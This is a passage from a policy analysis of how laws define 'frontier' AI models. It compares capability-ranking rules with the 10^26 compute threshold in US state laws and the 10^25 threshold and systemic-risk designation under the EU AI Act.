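To compare the rules numerically, let *B*(*t*) be the best score that any model has reached by time *t*, in years. A model with score *s* matches the best if *s* = *B*(*t*), and it is at most a year behind if *s* ≥ *B*(*t* − 1). The one-year rule therefore allows a gap of up to *B*(*t*) − *B*(*t* − 1) points, which is how much the best score has risen in the past year.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a suitable scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks, so it can compare models from different years even after the best ones have reached the top score on an older test. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch fixed the units by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

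GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still held the best score in October 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The table combines these results with earlier published scores for older models. Four of those are from an April ranking on the website Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which had confirmed only the score for Claude Opus 4.7 with Epoch.

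| Rule, applied on 23 October 2026 | Score needed | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best | Above 166 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Within about a point of the best | 166 | Those two, plus Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| At most a year behind the best | 150 | Those four, plus GPT-5.6 Sol (162), GPT-5.4 Pro (158), Gemini 3.1 Pro (157), Claude Opus 4.7 (156), Qwen3.5-Omni (155), Gemini 3 Pro (154) and GPT-5 (150) |

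The strict rule covers two models from two companies. The one-year rule covers at least eleven from four companies, and a complete list would probably be longer. Allowing a one-point tolerance doubles the number of models under the strict rule, so a legislature that used "match" in a law would have to specify how close a match must be.

Capability scores aren't precise enough to make comparing models easy. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points below its score in October. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because some errors may affect both scores in the same way. Epoch's new statistical method therefore matters because, according to Barry (2026) in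 *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Better statistics can show how likely it is that one model outperforms another, but somebody still has to decide what probability is high enough.

The numbers 130 and 150 are arbitrary, but changing them would only stretch or shift the scale, leaving every model's rank the same. The choice of benchmarks, which somebody also has to make, can change the ranks. Lee calculates separate scores for two fields and finds that Astra sets a record in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about software than mathematics, and one worried about biological weapons might want neither score. Epoch planned to let users who disagreed with its selection pick their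 own benchmarks.

Rankings can even depend on a model's settings. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the top models were tied at 62. A strict rule would have covered one company's model or several, depending on the setting.

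People who use "frontier" informally often don't rank models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo from the American think tank Third Way, named seven models as the current frontier, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. It omitted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, which was one point behind Anthropic's entry in the April ranking. The list looks more like a selection of prominent companies than the result of a test. Sexton says the technically correct definition matters less than a policy that captures the most worrying capabilities without holding back development.

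### Models that anyone can download

The choice of rule matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model now scores about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

The best score rose by about 17 points in a year, or 1.4 a month. If the lag in general capability is the same, the best open-weight model should be 8 to 10 points behind, at about 157 to 159. If the lag is only four months, it should be about 6 points behind, at roughly 161. In both cases the model easily passes the one-year rule and fails the strict one. A government could therefore exempt every open-weight model, without mentioning openness, by counting only models that match the best as frontier.

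*Frontier AI Auditing* reaches a similar result differently. Its definition can include open-weight models, but its proposals focus on closed ones. This is mainly because the proposed audits are meant to overcome a lack of access, which is often not a problem when anyone can download the model.

### What happens as the line moves

A relative definition never goes out of date. If a legislature had required a score of 150 in August 2025, the rule would have covered one or two models at first and a growing number a year later, until somebody amended it. Under the one-year rule, the threshold rises automatically as models improve. Because the rule stops covering older models, it also keeps the group small enough for a regulator to watch.

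Leaving old models behind is also its main weakness. By 18 November 2026, a year after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the score needed under the one-year rule had risen from 150 to about 154, so GPT-5 was no longer a frontier model, although nobody had made it safer. If a law had tied safety duties to the category, OpenAI could have stopped performing them for GPT-5.

An old model can even become more dangerous. The British discussion paper explains that better prompts, software tools and additional training on specialised data can raise a model's abilities at a small fraction of the original cost. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a light risk assessment of models already in use, for instance every three months. A rule that drops a model after a year would end these checks just as people were learning to get more out of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* partly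 allows for such later gains, because its boundary also shifts with the tools, permissions and operating environment that people give a model.

There can be good reasons to exempt an old model from special requirements. Anderljung and colleagues expect the category to change partly because society improves its defences. A model that can find flaws in widely used software, for example, becomes less of a threat once companies repair them. A one-year rule would work well if such repairs reliably took about a year. But defences against a new computer attack and a new disease are unlikely to take the same time to develop, and neither the Forum nor *Frontier AI Auditing* bases its year on an estimate of either.

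The rule also depends on the speed of progress in a way that has little to do with danger. If the best score stopped rising for a year, *B*(*t*) and *B*(*t* − 1) would be equal, and only the models tied for first place would remain in the category. A model one point behind would drop out even though it was as capable as before. Conversely, some model is always the best, so the category always has members, even if all of them are harmless.

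Anderljung and colleagues discuss a comparison that avoids some of these problems. A regulator could exempt every model that it expects to perform worse than the most capable model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Models would then leave the category because of evidence about safety, not because a rival had improved. But it is hard to predict which of two models is more capable. A new model might use less computing power than the one known to be safe but have a better algorithm or data. The regulator would have to tell trivial differences from risky ones, using information that companies may want to keep secret.

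Relative definitions also make it hard for developers to know before training whether special rules will apply. Under the strict rule, a company would have to predict both its own model's score and what its competitors will release. Under the one-year rule, a company that plans to release a model within 12 months would only have to predict its own model's score, because the score it will be measured against depends on models that are already available. Compute thresholds largely avoid this problem, although the EU's AI Act also refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

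### Objections to the word

Some critics would drop the word altogether. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, objects that "frontier AI" favours some companies and some harms over others. The essay on Schneier on Security also objects to the metaphor, because the idea of a frontier was used in American history to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and the writers fear it could do the same for AI.

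Some evidence supports Helfrich's point about companies. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum fund an organisation that defines "frontier" for its own membership. The British discussion paper names OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as frontier companies, and the government limited the summit to around 100 participants. A company that helps to define the most advanced models can gain prestige and a place in policy discussions, but it may also take on extra duties. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that rules which rely on industry expertise may end up favouring the industry, and they recommend seeking detailed input from academia and civil society first.

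The British government chose to focus its summit on deliberate misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other national and international processes, though it insisted that it didn't mean to minimise them. The Forum likewise concentrates on weapons and advanced cyberattacks. But people can use the word "frontier" without limiting themselves to these harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. Sexton uses the word throughout and still calls for action on discrimination, scams and fake sexual images made with less advanced models. The British government could also have held its summit without the word, inviting the same guests to discuss the same agenda under the title "the most capable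 models".

Defenders of the category argue that the newest models deserve special attention because people understand them least. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this argument but qualifies it with "all else equal". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that society is least prepared at the frontier and should therefore build its safeguards there. It adds that few firms make such models, so a government can oversee them without hiring many new officials.

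This is a good reason to examine the most capable models first, but a weaker one for examining only them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* notes that "frontier AI" is a helpful term for the most advanced models of the moment, but that AI governance shouldn't be confined to them. The argument from ignorance doesn't support a fixed period of 12 months either. If a model needs extra scrutiny because nobody understands it, the scrutiny should last until somebody does. Testers might manage that in three months for one model, while another could still have had no independent examination after a year.

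## The line at 10^26 operations in American law

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many operations the training will take, but it cannot know how the model will rank against its rivals. President Joe Biden set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a 2023 executive order. The order is no longer in force, but three states have since written the same number into law.

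### A stopgap that spread

Executive Order 14110 contained two definitions. The first defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can determine whether a model fits this description as objectively as they can measure the size of a dataset. For the reporting duties, the order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define "technical conditions" and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, a second, numerical definition applied, and companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological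 sequences (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to include safety test results and the measures protecting the model from theft.

The order also used 10<sup>26</sup> for a different problem, foreigners who rent American computers to train models for cyberattacks. Here too the number applied only until the Secretary made a proper determination, and the training also had to take place on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Models are unlikely to become useful for biological weapons and for cyberattacks at exactly the same amount of training, so the shared figure looks more like a general marker for very large models than a threshold for either danger.

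President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. By then the 10^26 threshold had also appeared in a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

### The reason for the number

The part of the order that sets the number gives no reason for it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* offers at least a partial reason. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or fewer, so a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> would have been a significant step into the unknown. Wiener defended the number similarly, as O'Brien reported in *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024). Wiener wrote that testers had already checked existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a line at 10<sup>26</sup> would exclude those models.

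This is a good argument for putting the line somewhere above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It doesn't favour 10<sup>26</sup> over 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> or 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and it doesn't show that anything dangerous happens at any of these values. People had measured only the size of the largest existing models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) goes further and argues that none of the current legal definitions has a strong technical basis.

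The argument also held only until February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). After that, a model no longer entered unknown territory just by crossing the line. California's SB 53 took effect almost a year later, so its supporters needed a different reason for keeping the number.

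### From one vetoed bill to three state laws

As SB 1047 went through the California legislature, a minimum training cost of $100 million replaced the capability test, which was meant to keep the definition useful as algorithms improved. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* doesn't name the stakeholders who objected before the change. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, a public critic of the compute threshold, asked in a podcast quoted by O'Brien what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. He was concerned about what would be lost if the rule held back a beneficial model, and a more accurate count of operations would not resolve that concern.

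Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated what it cost at the time to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip, rated at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, might reach 40% of that speed in practice, or 2.88 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. Training would take 34.7 million chip-hours, which comes to $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million.

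In 2024, the bill's cost threshold of $100 million roughly matched its compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only if failed runs counted towards the cost. At $69 million per 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer with no failed runs could have used about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before reaching $100 million. Falling prices would have widened the gap. If computing had become half as expensive, even a developer with Clark's allowance for failures could have used up to 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, so it could not have brought models that fell below $100 million back under the law. Extra training of a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million.

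After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California kept the 10<sup>26</sup> line in SB 53 but dropped the cost floor and the capability test, and reserved the strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor too, and it covered models made by distillation. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. As a result, the act covers large models that were cheap to train, but no longer covers small models distilled from large ones. Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, and the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, also uses it.

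The agreement between these texts is not evidence that the number is right, because the later ones follow the earlier ones. Still, Bommasani and colleagues note that harmonised state rules reduce the cost of compliance, and a developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois has to do the calculation only once. Many other numbers would have worked equally well if all three states had chosen the same one. At the federal level, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 has agencies assess how people might use advanced models in cyber operations.

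### Calculating the total

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

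A model with a trillion parameters (10<sup>12</sup>) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) takes about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, slightly more than the American line. If its developer stopped after 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the line. Training on a fifth less text would probably make the model slightly worse, but it would hardly make it safe.

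The design of the model matters more. A sparse model uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token, and *N* counts only those active parameters. If a tenth of the trillion parameters are active, training on the same 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is far below the American line but above the European Union's line of 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers choose sparse designs because they get more ability out of each operation, so the sparse model would probably have more than a tenth of the abilities of a model that uses all trillion parameters.

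The formula covers only pre-training, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of training compute typically do the same. A model estimated at 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on that basis could exceed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold if a law also counts later refinement.

### More ability from the same number of operations

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the requirement falls by a factor of three every year, what took 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research with a slower rate, in which algorithmic progress halves the requirement every nine months. That reduces it by a factor of 16 in three years, to about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. At either rate, a model equivalent to one that needed 10<sup>26</sup>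 operations in 2023 would fall below even the European line by late 2026.

This would be a problem even if researchers discovered a natural boundary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of the language model GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, when performance jumped. Critics say such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, because a model that gets steadily closer to the right sum scores zero until its answer is exactly right. Defenders reply that exactness is often what matters, just as people judge a self-driving car by its crashes. Even if the jump is real, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would let developers reach it with about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations three years later, and a law using the original number would miss the models that had just acquired the skill.

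Some developers start from an existing model. Distillation is the best-known method, but the Center for Data Innovation lists others. A developer can store a model's parameters less precisely (quantisation), remove the ones that contribute little (pruning), or convert an ordinary model into a sparse one (sparse upcycling). The result keeps much of the original's ability at a fraction of its training cost. California's rule works better when a company does this to its own model, since training the original already made it a frontier developer. A different company that distils the model through a paid service may never train anything near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's original provision on distillation would have helped with this case.

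In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. A law can include the operations used for this in its total, but they don't produce the same abilities as operations used to train on text, so two models with equal totals can differ greatly in the skills that worry a regulator. The total doesn't account for distribution, which also matters.

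Training compute also excludes the computing used to run the model. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations for a 10,000-token answer. Letting it reason for a hundred times as long raises that to 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one did not, but the training total stays the same. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that models with identical capabilities may be subject to different rules.

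### Up or down?

Almost everyone in this debate wants a way to update the number, but they disagree on whether to raise or lower it. The Senate version of SB 1047 would have lowered the effective line as algorithms improved, because it would have kept covering any model as capable as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. The Center for Data Innovation complains that a line meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred, and it wants the category to stay small, which would mean raising a compute line.

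The gap between these aims depends on how fast efficiency improves and how fast the largest training run grows. The table uses the threefold yearly gain in efficiency. It starts the largest training run at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 and multiplies it by 4.6 each year, the growth rate in Epoch AI's main scenario. The last column is an extrapolation, so actual training runs may have been smaller or larger.

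| What the line should do | Late 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same number of operations | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Cover every model as capable as a 10<sup>26</sup> model of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Stay at twice the largest training run | 10<sup>26</sup> | 9.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

All three rules gave the same threshold when Biden signed his order, but three years later the lowest and highest differ by a factor of about 2,600. Better measurements of efficiency would make the second row more accurate, and better data on training runs would improve the third, but a legislature would still have to choose which row to use. Somebody who fears a particular ability should want the second row, unless society has learned to defend itself against that ability in the meantime, while somebody who fears unknown dangers should want the third. Leaving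 the number alone addresses neither fear, though it lets companies know what threshold to expect.

### Forecasting how many models will cross

To forecast how many models will exceed a given compute threshold, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, the computing power that money buys and the length of the run. It assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many cluster near the top. It then extrapolates the yearly number of notable models, draws random samples from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

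In the main scenario, which assumes that the biggest training cluster will cost $200 billion by 2030, about 30 notable models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In a conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only about three models a year come near the largest training run, which gives 61 models by 2030. An aggressive scenario with a trillion-dollar cluster gives 528. Epoch AI also calculated 80% intervals within each scenario, but the differences between scenarios show more of the uncertainty. The scenarios also depend partly on judgement, because Epoch AI lowered the investment figures in the main and aggressive scenarios when the first version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

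*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also projects how releases will be distributed over training compute, then counts those above each line. Its 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 45 to 148 models above 10<sup>26</sup> and 103 to 306 above 10<sup>25</sup>. This forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's. If Epoch AI's count grew at a steady rate from 30 to 235, it would pass about 118 at the start of 2029, which is within the interval for 10<sup>26</sup>. But both forecasts use Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, so they could share its errors.

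Neither forecast counts exactly the models that a law would cover. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by refining V3, whereas a regulator might treat them as two. Both forecasts also leave out models that companies never announce. Fewer organisations have to comply than the number of models suggests, since two hundred models could come from a dozen companies, and a company can write one safety framework for all its models. A large number of models would be a bigger problem for a regulator that has to read a separate report on each one.

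*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines an alternative, a line that moves with the largest training run to date. If the line covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast would be 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. On the assumptions in the table, this line would have stood at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in late 2026. The rule is designed to keep the number of covered models manageable. But a single company could release its rivals from their duties with a training run more than ten times larger than anyone else's. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run to locate the line, and a competitor may keep that size secret.

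### A filter with no second test

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the best defence of a compute line, presenting it as a filter that picks out models for closer examination rather than a test of which ones are dangerous. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing, which developers can estimate in advance and outsiders may be able to verify afterwards. Because that computing costs millions of dollars, the filter also spares universities, small companies and individual researchers without listing them as exceptions.

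Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this. In a report written after Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, they concluded that policymakers shouldn't use training compute alone. If policymakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen. They observe that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of computing, and that the count doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face similarly told O'Brien that a widely used smaller model can affect society far more than a large experimental one.

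Much of the dispute is about the alternatives. In O'Brien's report, the computer scientist Sara Hooker says there is "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for SB 1047, grants that the thresholds don't capture exactly what people want them to. But he considers the number the best available and thinks its flaws are a poor argument for doing nothing. Comments on the draft by Bommasani and colleagues split in the same way. Some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the draft to dismiss them more strongly, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws.

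If the line is a filter, however, it should probably be lower. Closer examination can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets examined, so misses are the worse error at the first stage. Wiener and the drafters of the executive order put the line above every existing model, which keeps false alarms rare but allows more misses. That choice was easier to defend when testers had checked everything below the line than it is for a new sparse or distilled model that nobody has tested.

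The American state laws also lack a second test based on what the model can do. In the European Union, a developer whose model exceeds the line can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. California's definition depends only on the operation count. Supporters can reply that the consequences are modest, since SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information and doesn't forbid them to release a model. That reply would fail if a legislature attached heavier duties to the same definition, which is tempting once companies are used to it.

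The count also has to be trustworthy. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when regulated companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Checking a company's figure for training compute may require access to information about the computers it used. The cost threshold in SB 1047 would have been even easier to dispute, because it relied on the developer's own "reasonable" assessment.

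### The $500 million question

California applies a second test, based on the developer's revenue, which departs from the advice that Newsom had requested. Bommasani and colleagues point out that small organisations can build risky models, and warn that general measures of company size can cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids covering such firms, since a bank or a car maker must first train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it can still miss a small company with a risky model.

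At Clark's price of $104 million, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend about a fifth of it on one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Few companies with much less revenue could pay for such a run from sales alone. The revenue test is more useful to a start-up with rich investors and few customers, which could train a model with several times that many operations and still avoid the strictest duties, while an established competitor with a less capable model had to meet them.

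There is a case for treating the start-up more leniently. Writing a safety framework might cost both companies the same, but the money could matter much more to the start-up, and the public may benefit from having more competitors. In the earlier rule for decisions under uncertainty, this makes the loss from a false alarm, *F*, larger for the start-up. If the loss from a miss is 99 times *F* at the big company, the cut-off there is 1/100, or 1%. If *F* is twice as large at the start-up, its cut-off is 2/101, or about 2%. This justifies somewhat more tolerance, but not much, because a dangerous model harms people just as badly whoever made it.

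No study of AI models could show that the right figure is $500 million rather than $100 million or $2 billion. Economists could help by estimating what compliance costs companies of different sizes, but the legislature would still have to decide how much extra risk the public should bear so that small developers can grow. American law already reflects many choices of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the Fair Labor Standards Act spares businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping, and that banks face closer supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets.

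### Who may change the definition

Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce the most freedom, because the Secretary could have replaced the count of operations with a different kind of test. SB 1047 would have let a California agency change only the number. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, but the definition is part of a statute, so a recommended change has no effect until the legislature acts. The line was still at 10<sup>26</sup> when the Center for Data Innovation described the law in late August 2026. New York and Illinois statutes use the same definition. If California alone changed its number, the states would lose their uniformity, which is the best remaining argument for the line.

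The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, consult the private sector, and keep the definition up to date. Such a definition would track the danger somewhat more closely than a count of operations does. But developers would again have to wait until a model was finished to find out whether it counts, and the companies the agency consulted would have an interest in how it defined the term.

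An American agency would also face legal limits. Besides the public consultation, White House review typically adds several months to an important rule. Agencies can sometimes skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on advanced chips. Delay matters a great deal for thresholds based on computing power. In the 1990s, the government restricted exports of supercomputers above a certain theoretical speed and had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up. Theoretical speed eventually became obsolete as a measure, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

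Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with electric motors. A federal law regulates "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court would compare the two readings and choose the one it found more faithful to the statute.

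A federal law on "frontier models" could face the same problem. Suppose Congress copied the Senate version of SB 1047 and covered every model as capable as a 10<sup>26</sup> model of 2024. If an agency then announced that 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations were now enough, a company could challenge the number in court. Congress can prevent this by explicitly authorising the agency to define the term. But if Congress authorised it to change only the number, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough.

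A very broad authorisation carries a different risk, because the Constitution limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. Under current doctrine, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for failing to do so, both in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter rule, under which Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies may only fill in the details. If the Court adopted that rule, judges might have to decide whether defining "frontier model" is a policy decision or a detail.

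## The European Union's "systemic risk" and its line at 10^25 operations

Gorsuch's rule might stop an American agency from deciding which models belong in a regulated category, but the European Union has openly given that decision to its executive body, the European Commission. The AI Act sets a threshold in operations, as the American state laws do, but reaching it only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the category. The Commission can remove a model from the category or add one that never reached the threshold.

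### How the Act defines the category

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as ones that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government used nearly the same words for its 2023 summit. A "systemic risk" is one specific to these capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

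Neither definition contains a number, and the first doesn't mention danger. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is as capable as the best models, even if nobody has shown that it can do anything harmful.

Under Article 51, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities, and this presumption stands until somebody disproves it.

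### One model, several routes

Imagine a model called Alder, with 150 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. By the formula 6*ND*, pre-training takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the line. But the developer used a larger model, with 500 billion active parameters, to write a tenth of the text. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating that text took another 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Reinforcement learning adds 10<sup>24</sup> more, for a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Recital 111, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, includes synthetic data generation and refinement in the count as well as pre-training, so Alder is over the line.

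The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for the developer to estimate the total number of operations before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the line, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is slightly lower, the developer must keep counting, even after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training as part of the same model's life. On this reading, DeepSeek's R1 is a later stage of V3 rather than a second model. Arithmetic can settle whether Alder is over the line only because the Commission and the legislators have decided which operations belong to which model.

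When the developer notifies the Commission, Article 52 lets it argue that Alder "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the requirement. Suppose it forecasts a score of 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at a time when the best models score just above 166. A strict reading of "match or exceed" would exclude Alder. A rule that allowed a lag of one year would keep it in, since 150 points were enough in October 2026. The Commission's guidelines don't specify an acceptable gap. They describe the category as models "amongst" the most advanced, which is looser than "match or exceed", and they reject any fixed level of capability. Officials will consider test scores and how far the model's training compute exceeds the line, and the developer has to supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. An official would still have to judge whether a gap of about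 eight points is large enough to exclude Alder.

The Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time of notification, which may come before training. If Alder's developer forecasts 167 in October and releases the model eight months later, the best score may have risen by another 11 points. Alder would have counted as one of the most advanced models when the Commission considered the case, but it would be well behind by its release.

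The developer cannot avoid its duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of fulfilling those duties. This is sensible, because a model that left the category thanks to its safeguards would no longer have to keep them. The duties also continue to apply while officials consider a developer's argument. Before rejecting it, officials must let the developer be heard and see its file, and their decision must include reasons. If they accept the argument, they can reopen the case when the facts change.

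If Alder's developer uses no synthetic data and no reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the presumption doesn't apply. The Commission can still designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, but it has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, results on capability tests and the number of users. Annex XIII also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission notes that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

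Officials can count parameters and customers, but the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". If 12,000 European businesses use Alder, it meets the test for market impact, but the Commission may still decline to designate it.

It is also unclear whether reach alone is enough. If half of Europe's employers used a mediocre model to sort job applications, it could do widespread harm if it was biased. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses bias as an example of a risk that becomes systemic when many people use a model, and proposes a way to measure reach. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks, while Recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground. A company contesting a designation based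 on reach alone could cite the definition, and the Commission could cite the recital and the words "or an impact equivalent". Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no such procedure for models that were classified by their number of operations and have since fallen behind newer models.

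### Where the number and the comparison disagree

The comparison moves whenever a better model appears, while the number stays where it is until the Commission changes it. This produces four situations.

| Training compute | Among the most advanced | Clearly behind the most advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | In the category, and the developer must notify | Presumed to be in, unless the developer persuades the Commission |
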